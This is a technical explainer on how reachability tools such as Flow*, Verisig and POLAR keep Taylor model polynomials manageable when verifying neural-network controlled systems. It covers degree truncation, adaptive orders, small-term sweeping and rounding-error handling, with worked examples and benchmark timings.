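# Limiting Taylor model size in closed-loop neural network verification: degree limits, small-term removal and remainder handling

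## Taylor models in a loop of plant and neural controller

A neural-network controlled system consists of a physical process, called the plant, and a trained neural network that controls it. The plant might be a car or a quadrotor. The network receives measurements of the plant's state and outputs a command, such as an acceleration. Reachability analysis is used to determine which states the system can reach from a given set of starting points, and so whether it can reach an unsafe one. Several tools represent sets of states with Taylor models, which pair a polynomial with an error interval. The polynomials grow during the analysis, so a tool has to keep cutting them back, which reduces accuracy.

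### The loop and the reachability question

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard model, in which the network acts only at fixed moments. Every δ seconds, the network reads the state x and computes a control value u = κ(x), where κ is the function from the network's inputs to its outputs. The value u stays constant until the next reading, while the plant moves according to the differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u). The period between readings is called a control step, and the arrangement is called a zero-order hold. Current work still uses it. For example, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) applies it to robots that push objects and to quadrotors.

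There is often some ordinary arithmetic between the plant and the network. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analyses a spacecraft docking benchmark in which the network receives positions divided by 1,000 and velocities multiplied by two, and its outputs pass through a tanh function before they become thrust. An analysis has to carry sets of states through these steps as well.

Without noise, the initial state x₀ and the time t determine the system's state at t, written φ(x₀, t), where φ is called the flow map. Bounded-time reachability is the problem of finding every state that φ reaches from a set X₀ of initial states within K control steps. The problem uses a set because sensor errors make the exact initial state unknown, and because a designer may want a guarantee for a whole region of initial states. Simulation can't give that guarantee because it tests only finitely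 many of the infinitely many states in the region.

The exact set of reachable states can rarely be computed. Most nonlinear equations have no closed-form flow map. One exception is dx/dt = 1 + x², whose flow map is tan(t + arctan x₀), a teaching example in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, 2012). According to Iraky and Sogokon (2026), in *TERA*, exact computation works in practice only for special classes of linear systems. Without a time bound, no algorithm can decide in general whether a neural-network controlled system reaches a given state.

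So the tools instead compute an enclosure, a set that contains every reachable state and probably some others. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it contains any, the system may be unsafe, or the overlap may come only from the enclosure's conservatism, the amount by which it exceeds the true reachable set.

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, encountered the first case in Mountain Car, a benchmark where an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain the momentum to climb another. They tried to prove that a trained network earns a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between -0.6 and -0.4. They split this range into thirteen pieces and proved the claim on twelve. The proof failed on the last piece, from -0.6 to -0.59, and they then found that a run from -0.6 scored only 88. The failure was informative because it reflected a real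 violation of the claim, whereas one caused by conservatism would have taught the user nothing about the car.

To build the enclosure, a tool divides each control step into shorter time steps and encloses the states of each one in turn. The enclosure for a single time step is a flowpipe. The set of states at the end of the time step is the starting set for the next flowpipe, so an early error affects everything computed after it.

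### Taylor models and their arithmetic

A Taylor model is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial over a box of variables and I is an interval called the remainder. It encloses a function f if f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the box. Its order is the highest total degree the polynomial may keep. Such enclosures date from around 1980, and Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino popularized them from 1996 on. The polynomial is usually a Taylor expansion around the middle of the box, hence the name, but any polynomial works if the remainder covers the error.

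Chen (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models*, gives the exponential function on [-1, 1] as an example. At order 2 his Taylor model is

(1 + x + x²/2, [-0.25, 0.25]),

and at order 4 it is

(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24, [-0.02266, 0.02266]).

Two more terms shrink the remainder elevenfold. The order 4 interval comes from Lagrange's formula for the error of a Taylor expansion, evaluated in interval arithmetic as exp([-1, 1]) · [-1, 1]⁵ / 5!. This bound is valid but loose, since the true error never exceeds 0.01. At order 2 the formula would give about ±0.453, considerably wider than Chen's interval, while the actual error peaks at about 0.218 when x = 1. A remainder only has to contain the error, so two valid remainders for the same polynomial can differ a lot in width.

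Addition works part by part:

(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂).

For multiplication, write the two enclosed functions as p₁ + e₁ and p₂ + e₂, with each error e somewhere in its remainder. The product is p₁p₂ + p₁e₂ + p₂e₁ + e₁e₂. The first piece is a polynomial and can stay one. The other pieces contain unknown errors, so they go into the new remainder:

(p₁, I₁) · (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂, Int(p₁)·I₂ + Int(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂),

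where Int(p) is an interval that contains all values of p over the box. This is the plain form of the rule, with no limit on the degree.

For example, squaring the order 2 model of exp(x) gives a model that must enclose exp(2x). Its polynomial is 1 + 2x + 2x² + x³ + x⁴/4, which has twice the degree of the original. The original polynomial takes values between 0.5 and 2.5, so the new remainder is [-1.3125, 1.3125], more than five times as wide as the original remainder.

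### Why the polynomial matters

Plain intervals take far less computation than Taylor models, but they don't record how quantities depend on each other. For example, if x lies in [-1, 1], then x - x is always zero. Interval arithmetic gives [-1, 1] - [-1, 1] = [-2, 2] because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Taylor models give (x, [0, 0]) - (x, [0, 0]) = (0, [0, 0]) because both polynomials are expressions in the same variable, so they cancel.

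Interval arithmetic also overestimates the ranges of less trivial expressions. Chen takes x - x² on [-1, 1], whose true range is [-2, 0.25]. Term-by-term interval evaluation gives [-2, 1], and rewriting the expression as x(1 - x) gives [-2, 2]. Makino and Berz, in *Taylor Model Based Verified Integration for the Volterra Equations*, attribute most of the overestimation in interval arithmetic to this loss of functional dependence. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov point out in *On Taylor Model Based Integration of ODEs* that it can make interval-based integration of differential equations break down altogether for some problems.

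Taylor models only partly avoid the dependency problem of interval arithmetic. Suppose the state is known as (x, [-0.1, 0.1]) and a computation subtracts it from itself. The polynomials cancel, but the remainders add up to [-0.2, 0.2], even though the true answer is zero. The polynomial records how the state depends on the initial state, but the remainder is a plain interval. Any method that shrinks the polynomial by moving terms into the remainder therefore loses those terms' dependence on the initial state.

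### Flow*, Verisig and POLAR

Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan (2013) introduced Flow*, a tool for analysing the plant, as an implementation of their flowpipe method from the year before. It handles nonlinear differential equations and hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden jumps between modes. It checks whether the resulting flowpipes intersect an unsafe set.

In 2018, Verisig, from the University of Pennsylvania, brought neural controllers to Flow* by encoding them as differential equations, like the plant. The sigmoid function σ, a common nonlinearity in neural networks, satisfies a simple differential equation. If g(t) = σ(tx), then dg/dt = x·g·(1 - g), and g runs from 0.5 at t = 0 to σ(x) at t = 1. Each layer of the network becomes one mode of a hybrid system with its own artificial clock, and Flow* solves the network and plant together. Its successor, *Verisig 2.0*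 (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021), drops this encoding and propagates Taylor models through the neurons directly, while Flow* still handles the plant.

POLAR, also from 2021, passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer as well. It accepts activation functions that have no Taylor expansion at a corner, such as ReLU, which maps negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It also slows the remainder growth caused by the wrapping effect, the error from enclosing a rotated or sheared set in a new box at every step. Its 2023 successor, POLAR-Express, is faster. Shen and Chou count POLAR among the tools built on Flow*.

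### Once round the loop

As a toy example, let the plant be dx/dt = u and the network be a single neuron with u = -tanh(x). Each control step lasts half a second, and the initial states are all numbers between -0.5 and 0.5. The controller always pushes the state towards zero, so the set of states should shrink.

The analysis begins by writing the initial set as a Taylor model. Its polynomial is x₀, with x₀ ranging over [-0.5, 0.5], and its remainder is zero.

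Next comes the network. In each layer the tool multiplies the incoming Taylor models by the layer's weights and adds the biases. These operations are linear, so the degree stays where it was. Then the activation function acts on the result. The tool approximates the activation by a polynomial of its own with its own remainder, valid over the range of values that can arrive at that neuron, and substitutes the incoming Taylor model into it. Here the polynomials are composed for the first time, and in a real network it happens at every neuron of every nonlinear layer. In the toy, tanh(x) on [-0.5, 0.5] lies within 0.004 of x - x³/3, so the control value becomes

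(-x₀ + x₀³/3, [-0.004, 0.004]).

The plant's turn follows. The tool treats u as an extra state variable that doesn't change during the control step, and looks for a polynomial that describes the motion from a local starting state y. Flow* can find it by Picard iteration: substitute a trial solution into the right-hand side of the differential equation, integrate over time, add y, and repeat. For the earlier example dx/dt = 1 + x², starting from the trial solution y, the first pass gives y + t + y²t. The second gives

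y + t + y²t + yt² + t³/3

once terms above degree 4 are gone, and a third pass changes nothing. Composition occurs inside this procedure too, since the x² in the equation squares the trial polynomial at every pass.

The polynomial still lacks a remainder. To find one, the tool attaches a trial interval and runs the Picard step again. If the resulting interval lies inside the trial interval, the trial interval is a valid remainder, and further passes can tighten it. If not, the tool widens the trial interval and tries again. In the 2012 paper, Chen and colleagues try [-1, 1] on their example over 0.2 units of time and get back [-0.6, 0.82], so [-1, 1] is valid.

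What the tool has now is a description of the motion in terms of the local starting state y. To recover the dependence on x₀, it substitutes the Taylor model of the current state for y. This is another composition, and it recurs at every time step of every control step. The toy plant needs no iteration at all, because with u constant the state is simply y + tu. Substituting x₀ for y and the network's output for u, and setting t = 0.5, gives the state at the end of the first control step:

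(x₀/2 + x₀³/6, [-0.002, 0.002]).

The Taylor model's range is about ±0.273, which is a tight enclosure of the true range, ±0.269. Even with exact bounds on the network's output, interval arithmetic would add ±0.231 of motion to the initial ±0.5 and give ±0.731. That result would suggest that the controller might be driving the system away from zero, when it actually pulls every state towards zero. The control value cancels part of the state only because it depends on that state, and interval arithmetic does not track this dependence, just as in the x - x example.

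*Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* describes the same problem in tools that use one kind of set for the plant and another for the network. Each conversion loses dependence, and the accumulated error soon makes the result useless. Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig 2.0 with NNV, a tool that bounds the network's output and passes the bounds to a separate plant analysis. On the thirteen benchmark settings where they ran both, Verisig 2.0 proved the required property in twelve and NNV in none. The tools also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tracking dependence. Wang and colleagues find that methods that only bound ranges often do well on simple cases, while carrying multivariate polynomials through the loop often takes a lot of computation.

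The second control step of the toy example shows why the computation grows. The network now receives x₀/2 + x₀³/6 instead of x₀, and the activation polynomial cubes it, which produces a term in x₀⁹ even with one neuron and a very simple plant. A third control step would raise the degree to 27 if the tools did not cap the order.

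## How fast the polynomials grow, and what a degree limit costs

The toy loop's single neuron tripled the degree at every control step. Real controllers have several nonlinear layers, and each one multiplies the degree. Suppose a tool replaces every activation function with a cubic polynomial. A layer that receives a polynomial of degree d then returns one of degree 3d, so four layers turn the initial state, which has degree 1, into a control value of degree 3⁴ = 81. Even if the plant's equations are linear, the next state also has degree 81, and the second pass through the network raises it to 81 · 81 = 6,561.

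### Term counts and the cost of multiplication

A high degree matters because of the number of terms it allows. A polynomial in n variables with total degree at most k can have up to

C(n+k, k) = (n+k)! / (n! · k!)

terms. The formula counts the ways to share out k factors among n variables when some factors may go unused.

| Order k | 2 variables | 6 variables | 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 28 | 91 |
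| 3 | 10 | 84 | 455 |
| 4 | 15 | 210 | 1,820 |
| 81 | 3,403 | 504,981,379 | about 417 trillion |

The bottom row is the limit after one pass through the four cubic layers. Each count is for one polynomial, and every state variable and neuron has its own polynomial. The plant's flowpipe also has time as a variable, which raises the order 4 count for six states from 210 to 330.

Actual polynomials can be much smaller than the formula allows. The toy's degree 9 polynomial has five of the ten possible terms, because tanh produces only odd powers. Chen notes that a Taylor expansion may lack many of the possible terms, but that long computations often end in large polynomials anyway.

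The number of terms determines how long multiplication takes. The ordinary method multiplies every term of one polynomial by every term of the other, then adds up the products that have the same powers, so two dense polynomials with N terms each require N² coefficient products. At order 4, that is 210² = 44,100 products with six variables and about 3.3 million with twelve, so doubling the number of variables multiplies the work by about 75. Substituting a polynomial into a cubic activation takes two such multiplications for each neuron.

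Faster methods exist in theory. *Fast Multivariate Power Series* gives an algorithm for truncated products whose running time grows linearly with the number of coefficients, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the algorithm drops the terms above the degree limit, and a Taylor model needs a bound on those terms to include in its remainder.

### Cutting at order k

Degree truncation stops the growth. The user chooses an order k, and whenever an operation produces terms of higher degree, the tool removes them from the polynomial and adds their range to the remainder. For multiplication, let pe be the sum of all terms of p₁·p₂ with degree above k. The order k product is

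(p₁, I₁) · (p₂, I₂) = (p₁·p₂ - pe, Int(p₁)·I₂ + I₁·Int(p₂) + I₁·I₂ + Int(pe)).

This product differs from the plain rule only in subtracting pe and adding an extra interval at the end. Flow* uses it, and Huang and colleagues define the same product for POLAR. With six variables and k = 4, each neuron's polynomial has at most 210 terms, however many layers and control steps came before it.

Truncating a product saves work mainly in the next multiplication, because the tool still has to bound the terms it drops. Two dense order 4 polynomials in six variables have a product with up to 3,003 terms. The tool keeps 210 and bounds the other 2,793. Only 1,820 of the 44,100 coefficient products contribute to the terms it keeps. The next multiplication then starts from 210 terms instead of 3,003.

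Integration also requires removing high-degree terms, because integrating over time raises the degree of every term by one. The tool removes these terms first and integrates the rest. It then multiplies the range of the removed terms and the old remainder by the length of the time step, so a step of 0.02 makes both 50 times smaller.

To compose two polynomials, the tool writes the outer one in nested form, such as c₀ + x(c₁ + x(c₂ + c₃x)). It can then substitute the inner polynomial through repeated additions and multiplications, dropping terms above the degree limit after each multiplication. Chen's example is exp(sin x) at order 3. Substituting x - x³/6 into 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 gives a polynomial of degree 9. The cubic terms cancel, so truncating at order 3 leaves 1 + x + x²/2. If x ranges over [-1, 1], a term-by-term bound puts the sum of the discarded terms between -0.27 and 0.12. This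 bound excludes the errors of the two Taylor polynomials, which must be added.

Picard iteration first finds a polynomial and then checks a trial remainder. In the first phase, the tool drops high-degree terms without bounding them, since the later check will account for them. It can also start with a low degree limit and raise it by one per pass until it reaches k. Chen's example is the system dx/dt = 1 + y, dy/dt = -x². If x and y also stand for the starting values, the first pass keeps terms up to degree 1 and gives (x + t, y), and the second keeps terms up to degree 2 and gives (x + t + yt, y). The early cuts do no harm because integration raises every degree by one, so the terms up to degree i depend only on terms up to degree i - 1 from the pass before.

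When the tool checks the remainder, it must bound the terms it cuts, and these bounds limit how small the remainder can get. Chen runs the check on this system at order 3, with x in [-1, 1], y in [-0.5, 0.5], a time step of 0.02 and a trial remainder of ±0.1. The new remainder for x is ±0.0023. Most of that is the trial remainder multiplied by 0.02, which another pass would shrink again. But the check also produces the degree-4 term -x²t²/2, which lies in [-0.0002, 0]. Every further pass produces and cuts this term again, so at order 3 the remainder for x stays at least 0.0002 wide. At order 4 the term stays in the polynomial.

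### A product worked through

Chen also multiplies the Taylor models (6 + 5y + y², [-0.1, 0.1]) and (-2 - 4y - y², [-0.1, 0.1]) at order 2, with y in [-1, 1]. The full product of the polynomials is

-12 - 34y - 28y² - 9y³ - y⁴.

Order 2 keeps the first three terms and cuts the last two. The new remainder has four parts:

| Part | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Int(6 + 5y + y²) · [-0.1, 0.1] | [-1.2, 1.2] | 2.4 |
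| Int(-2 - 4y - y²) · [-0.1, 0.1] | [-0.7, 0.7] | 1.4 |
| [-0.1, 0.1] · [-0.1, 0.1] | [-0.01, 0.01] | 0.02 |
| Int(-9y³ - y⁴) | [-10, 9] | 19 |
| Sum | [-11.91, 10.91] | 22.82 |

The cut terms account for 19 of the 22.82. Bounding them more tightly would hardly help, because the polynomial -9y³ - y⁴ falls steadily from 8 at y = -1 to -10 at y = 1, so even a perfect bound has width 18.

The more serious loss is that the remainder, which now covers the cut terms, is the same for every y. At y = 0, the cut terms -9y³ and -y⁴ are both zero and the true product lies between -12.81 and -11.21, but the order 2 model allows anything from -23.91 to -1.09.

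In a closed loop this loss grows with time, as the toy example shows when the tool runs it at order 1. The network's cubic term x₀³/3 goes into the remainder, so the state after the first control step is (x₀/2, [-0.023, 0.023]) instead of (x₀/2 + x₀³/6, [-0.002, 0.002]). Both models have the same range, about ±0.273, so the loss is not yet visible in the range.

In the second control step, the controller again removes nearly half of the state. At order 3, the polynomials for state and control partly cancel, and the coefficient of x₀³ drops from 1/6 to 5/48. At order 1, the old remainder enters once through the state and again through the control value. Interval arithmetic can't cancel these two contributions, so they add up and the remainder grows to ±0.038, even though the controller pushes the state towards zero. The order-1 enclosure is now ±0.163, compared with ±0.142 at order 3 and a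 true range of ±0.138.

### How to bound the cut terms

The width of Int(pe) depends on how the tool computes it. The simplest method bounds each term separately and adds the results. A second method rewrites the polynomial in Horner form, the nested form that tools also use for composition, before bounding it. This takes fewer operations and often gives a narrower interval, though not always, as the earlier example of x - x² showed. A third method, subdivision, splits the box into smaller boxes, bounds the polynomial on each one and takes the union.

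The choice of coordinates matters as well. Chen's two models can also use the variable x = y + 3, which ranges over [2, 4]. They enclose exactly the same functions, but the order 2 product now has the remainder [-234.51, 178.51]. That is 413.02 wide, eighteen times as wide as before. The next table shows what each method gives for the cut terms in both versions:

| Method | -9y³ - y⁴, y in [-1, 1] | 3x³ - x⁴, x in [2, 4] |
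|---|---|---|
| Term by term | [-10, 9] | [-232, 176] |
| Horner form | [-10, 10] | [-64, 64] |
| 20 pieces, term by term | [-10, 8.35] | [-78.1, 13.7] |
| Exact range | [-10, 8] | [-64, 8.55] |

In the centred variable y, all the methods come close to the exact range, though Horner form is the worst. In x, the terms 3x³ and -x⁴ are both large and mostly cancel. Bounding each term separately ignores this cancellation, but Horner form accounts for much of it through the factor 3 - x. The exact range is also four times wider in x than in y. The high powers of y stay small near the centre of the box, so cutting them removes less.

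For this reason, Flow* rewrites its models over variables that range over [-1, 1] before bounding them. A product of powers then lies in [0, 1] if every exponent is even and in [-1, 1] otherwise, so Flow* can bound it from the exponents alone. Chen compared this method with Horner form on nine systems of two to nine variables. Using the exponents was 27% to 38% faster, because converting to Horner form is slow when there are many variables. It also gave slightly narrower final enclosures on all nine systems. On a seven-variable biological model, the time fell from 110 to 72 seconds and the enclosure width from 0.1077 to 0.1070.

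Subdivision can get as close to the exact range as the user likes, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Splitting each of n variables into N pieces gives Nⁿ boxes, while the excess shrinks only in proportion to 1/N. With six variables and twenty pieces each, there are 64 million boxes.

Splitting the initial set has the same drawback. Chen tried it on a swinging spring with four state variables. A solver based on plain intervals failed on the whole initial set. After Chen split each variable's range into ten pieces, giving 10,000 boxes, the solver finished in 1,218 seconds. Flow* reached a comparable enclosure in 532 seconds at order 6 without splitting.

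Other tools use methods meant to tighten the bound with less computation. Nextjournal's *Bounders for TaylorModels* recommends range bounders, which directly bound the minimum and maximum of a Taylor model, as more efficient than splitting the box further. In *Implementation of Taylor models in CORA 2018*, Althoff, Grebenyuk and Kochdumper (2018) found that combining interval arithmetic with Taylor models was faster and more accurate than using Taylor models alone.

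Computing each bound only once also saves time. When Flow* refines a remainder, every pass uses the same polynomials, so the intervals Int(p₁), Int(p₂) and Int(pe) don't change. Chen stores them during the first pass and reuses them in later passes. On a two-variable jet engine model, this cut the time from 9.2 to 2.3 seconds at order 5 and from 313 to 47 seconds at order 11.

### What each extra order costs

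The jet engine model also shows how computing time grows with the order. Its equations are dx/dt = -y - 1.5x² - 0.5x³ - 0.5 and dy/dt = 3x - y. In his 2015 tests, Chen computed 100 flowpipes at three different orders, then added terms of degree 6 and degree 9 to the equations and ran the tests again. He tried three methods of building the Taylor polynomial. The table gives the fastest and slowest times in seconds, on a desktop processor of the time:

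| Highest degree in the equations | Order 5 | Order 8 | Order 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2–2.8 | 19.4–23.7 | 47.3–71.5 |
| 6 | 7.7–11.8 | 86.4–101.8 | 368–513 |
| 9 | 14.1–24.0 | 167–234 | 914–1,607 |

A dense polynomial in two states and time has 56 terms at order 5 and 364 at order 11, 6.5 times as many. If the work grows with the square of the term count, order 11 should take about 42 times as long. The measured factors range from 21 for the original equations to 87 for the degree-9 equations, so this estimate is the right order of magnitude.

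The three methods differ partly in when they truncate. One derives a general polynomial in advance and reuses it at every time step, so it can't truncate until it fills in the details of a particular step. It was the fastest at order 11 on the original model but the slowest once the equations had degree 9. The fastest method on the degree-9 equations, at 914 seconds, truncates at every stage.

### Fixed, adaptive and per-variable orders

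A fixed order must be high enough for the hardest part of the motion, which wastes time on the rest. Flow* therefore also accepts a range of orders and a limit on the remainder of each time step. Each new step starts one order below the order used in the previous step. If the remainder check succeeds with the given limit, the tool accepts the flowpipe. Otherwise, it raises the order by one and tries again. The run fails if the highest order in the range is not enough.

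The user can also set a separate range for each state variable. In that case the tool first raises the order only for variables that missed their limit, and raises the others if that doesn't help. Chen and colleagues give the example of a clock variable, which needs only order 1 even when other variables change quickly.

Chen tested these settings on three standard systems. The Brusselator is a two-variable model of a chemical reaction. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection, and the Rössler attractor both have three variables and are chaotic, so nearby states move apart quickly. Each entry gives the computing time and the width of the final enclosure in the first variable:

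| Setting | Brusselator | Lorenz | Rössler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step and order | 15.9 s, 0.0096 | 767.5 s, 0.895 | 176.7 s, 1.401 |
| Adaptive step, fixed order | 4.7 s, 0.0113 | 522.5 s, 1.399 | 143.9 s, 1.478 |
| Adaptive order | 5.4 s, 0.0162 | 436.6 s, 1.123 | 49.8 s, 1.576 |
| Per-variable order | 5.1 s, 0.0173 | 403.5 s, 1.125 | 44.5 s, 1.608 |

The fixed orders were 5, 8 and 7, and the adaptive ranges were 3 to 5, 6 to 10 and 5 to 8. On the Rössler attractor, adaptive orders took 28% of the time for an enclosure 12% wider. On the Lorenz system, they were faster than adaptive steps and gave a narrower enclosure, even though the tool could go up to order 10. On the Brusselator, however, adaptive steps were faster and more accurate, while adaptive orders widened the enclosure by 69%.

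Chen describes the Brusselator's loss of accuracy as small, which is fair in absolute terms, since the initial set was 0.2 wide. But the widths in the table include the true spread of the states, which is the same in every row of a column, so the conservatism grew by a larger percentage than the width did.

Per-variable orders saved more time in all three tests, between 6% and 11%. Chen warns that they can be slower than a common order when the variables depend strongly on each other, because the tool raises only some of the orders at first and then has to raise them all.

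Chen and colleagues had already reported larger gains in 2013, on eleven systems that switch between modes. Adaptive orders were the fastest setting on all of them. One navigation problem with fourteen modes took 567 seconds with a fixed step and order, 117 with adaptive steps and 61 with adaptive orders. But the adaptive-order runs on that problem also used time steps five times as long as those in the fixed runs, so part of the gain may come from the longer steps. Flow* could not adapt the step and the order at the same time.

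### When a higher order stops helping

Raising the order removes only the error from cutting terms. In the worked product, order 3 leaves just -y⁴ to cut, and the remainder's width falls from 22.82 to 4.82. At order 4 no terms are cut, and the width is 3.82. Higher orders give the same width, because all of it comes from the ±0.1 remainders of the two factors. After many control steps, most of a remainder may be inherited from earlier remainders, and a higher order can't turn it back into a polynomial.

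For some activation functions, a higher order can increase the error. The Taylor series of tanh around zero converges only for inputs between about -1.57 and 1.57. At an input of 2, where tanh is 0.964, the Taylor polynomial is off by 1.6 at order 3, by 2.6 at order 5 and by 4.3 at order 7. A neuron whose inputs range over [-2, 2] therefore needs a different kind of polynomial or a narrower range. POLAR can use Bernstein polynomials, which Huang and colleagues build from the function's values across the whole range instead of its derivatives at one point.

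When the cut terms do dominate, the user can either raise the order or shorten the time step. Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám (2015), in *Flow\* 1.2*, advise raising the order first, and say that high orders with long steps usually perform better than low orders with short ones. But high orders may take too long for systems with more than six variables, so for those they suggest a larger cutoff threshold, which drops more of the small terms.

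They followed this advice in their own tests on an electrical circuit. They let the order vary between 3 and 6 for two and four variables, then fixed it at 4 from six variables on and raised the cutoff threshold as the circuit grew. The time rose from 73 seconds for six variables to 402 for twelve, a factor of 5.5. With dense polynomials, each multiplication would have taken about 50 times as much work for twelve variables as for six. Each voltage in this circuit depends directly only on its neighbours, so many of the possible terms were probably missing or very small.

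Tools for neural controllers tend to use low orders. POLAR's tests, for example, use orders 2, 3 and 4. DiffReach (Shen and Chou, 2026) goes lower, keeping only a constant and the linear terms, plus, optionally, the products of time with each variable. It does this because higher-order Taylor models scale poorly to large networks and because it runs on graphics processors, which work best with fixed-size arrays. For a group of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, the linear version has 74 coefficients per state variable, while a dense order 4 polynomial would have about 1.35 million. DiffReach enclosed 100 time steps of this system in 0.2 seconds.

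For the quadrotors, the resulting enclosures gave position ranges that were on average 1.37 times as wide as those Shen and Chou found by simulating 100,000 sampled starting points. For a robot arm with ten joints, the enclosure of the arm's tip was 1.75 times as wide as the sampled range in one direction and 1.96 times in the other. Sampling can miss extreme states, so the true excess may be smaller. The low degree is only one possible cause of that excess. Splitting the arm's initial set into 512 parts reduced the ratios to 1.53 and 1.44 but increased the computing time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

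## Moving small terms into the remainder

A degree limit caps the number of terms regardless of their size. An order 4 polynomial in six variables can have 210 terms, and many of them may be too small to affect the enclosure noticeably, but each one is still used in every later multiplication. Sweeping moves these small terms into the remainder, whatever their degree. *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (Collins, Geretti and colleagues, 2023), which describes the reachability tool Ariadne, attributes the efficiency of Taylor models to sweeping.

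### How Flow* sweeps

The user sets a cutoff threshold ε. After multiplying two Taylor models, Flow* computes the range of each term in the product over the domain. If the range lies in [-ε, ε], Flow* removes the term from the polynomial and adds the range to the remainder.

Suppose ε is 10⁻⁸, x and y range over [-1, 1], and a multiplication gives

(0.5x + 0.02xy + 4·10⁻⁹x² - 3·10⁻⁹x²y, [-10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶]).

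The third term lies in [0, 4·10⁻⁹] and the fourth in [-3·10⁻⁹, 3·10⁻⁹], so Flow* removes both. This leaves

(0.5x + 0.02xy, [-1.003·10⁻⁶, 1.007·10⁻⁶]).

The result is still a valid enclosure, because each removed term always lies in the interval that replaced it.

The saving grows with the number of terms. Suppose 150 of the 210 terms in the six-variable polynomial have ranges within ±10⁻⁸. Sweeping them adds at most 150 · 10⁻⁸ = 1.5·10⁻⁶ to the remainder's half-width and leaves 60 terms. Multiplying two such polynomials then takes 60² = 3,600 coefficient products instead of 44,100, about a twelfth as many. But the product can have up to 210 terms again, even after degree truncation, so Flow* sweeps after every multiplication rather than only once per time step.

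### Why the range matters

The maximum size of a term depends on both its coefficient and the range of its variables. If x stays within ±0.01, the term 0.001x³ never exceeds 10⁻⁹ in size, but if x ranges over [-10, 10], the same term can reach 1. After x is rescaled to a variable z that ranges over [-1, 1], the magnitude of the coefficient equals the term's maximum size. The term becomes 10⁻⁹z³ in the first case, where x = 0.01z, and z³ in the second, where x = 10z.

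On [-1, 1], every product of powers has a maximum absolute value of 1, so comparing a term's coefficient with ε gives the same answer as computing the term's range. Ariadne scales every domain to [-1, 1] and can therefore add the absolute value of each removed coefficient to its error bound. It stores this bound as a single number e, representing the remainder [-e, e], so removing a term that lies in [0, 4·10⁻⁹] widens the remainder on both sides.

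In Flow*'s flowpipes, time runs from zero to the length of the time step, while the other variables range over [-1, 1]. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) prints part of a polynomial that shows how much this matters. Ariadne computed it for the first time step, about 0.02 long, of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two variables. One of its terms is 0.00001266·t²z₁⁴z₂, where z₁ and z₂ range over [-1, 1]. Since t² is at most 0.0004, the term's range is only about ±5.1·10⁻⁹. With ε at 10⁻⁸, a test on the coefficient would keep this term, but a test on the range would remove it. The remainder is about ±9.9·10⁻⁹, so removing the term would enlarge it by about half.

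### Cutting by size and cutting by degree

The same polynomial contains the terms -0.0035t²z₂², which has degree 4 and a size of at most 1.4·10⁻⁶, and 0.02437t²z₁³, which has degree 5 and can reach 9.7·10⁻⁶. Degree truncation at order 4 keeps the smaller term and removes the larger one, whereas sweeping removes the smaller term first as the cutoff threshold rises.

The difference can be much greater. Take

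x + 10⁻¹⁵xy + 0.8x⁵

on [-1, 1]. Truncation at order 4 keeps the negligible xy term and adds ±0.8 to the remainder. Sweeping with ε = 10⁻⁸ removes only the xy term and adds ±10⁻¹⁵.

Sweeping has its own weakness, which is that it puts no limit on the degree. For example, the polynomial

((x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆)/6)¹²

has 6,188 terms when multiplied out. With ε = 10⁻⁸, sweeping removes only 36 of them, those in which one variable has an exponent of 11 or 12. The other 6,152 terms stay, and multiplying the polynomial by itself would take nearly 38 million coefficient products. Truncation at order 4 does badly here too, since every term has degree 12. It removes the whole polynomial, and a term-by-term bound replaces it with an interval almost 2 wide, although the true range is [0, 1].

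Flow* combines a degree limit with small-term removal. A sample settings file in Chen's thesis fixes the order at 8 and the cutoff threshold at 10⁻¹⁵. The order caps the number of terms, and removing terms below the threshold reduces it further.

### Rounding error in the coefficients

Sweeping goes back to Makino and Berz's software COSY Infinity, which Collins and colleagues describe as the first package to implement Taylor models. COSY has its own cutoff threshold, and it also uses the remainder to account for rounding error in the coefficients.

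COSY stores coefficients as floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. This format can't represent even a simple coefficient such as 1/6 exactly, and adding or multiplying coefficients usually introduces further error. If the tool ignored these errors, the true function could lie slightly outside the enclosure. To prevent this, a tool can bound the rounding error over the domain and add the bound to the remainder, much as it does when sweeping terms. It can handle rounding and sweeping in one pass through the terms, with a separate running total for each.

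*Taylor models and floating-point arithmetic* is the primary account of how COSY moves small terms into the remainder. It presents COSY's algorithms for multiplying a Taylor model by a number and for adding or multiplying two Taylor models, and proves that their results always contain the true function despite rounding.

Flow* stores each coefficient as an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up so that the interval always contains the exact coefficient. Multiplying two interval coefficients can take eight rounded multiplications, four for each end of the result, so each coefficient product that sweeping avoids can save eight multiplications rather than one. Flow* occasionally narrows each interval coefficient to a single number, which is valid only if the remainder is enlarged to cover the difference.

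Some tools don't bound rounding errors. Collins and colleagues note that Taylor model operations in CORA, a reachability toolbox for MATLAB, use floating-point approximations. The resulting enclosures could in principle miss a reachable state by about the size of the rounding error.

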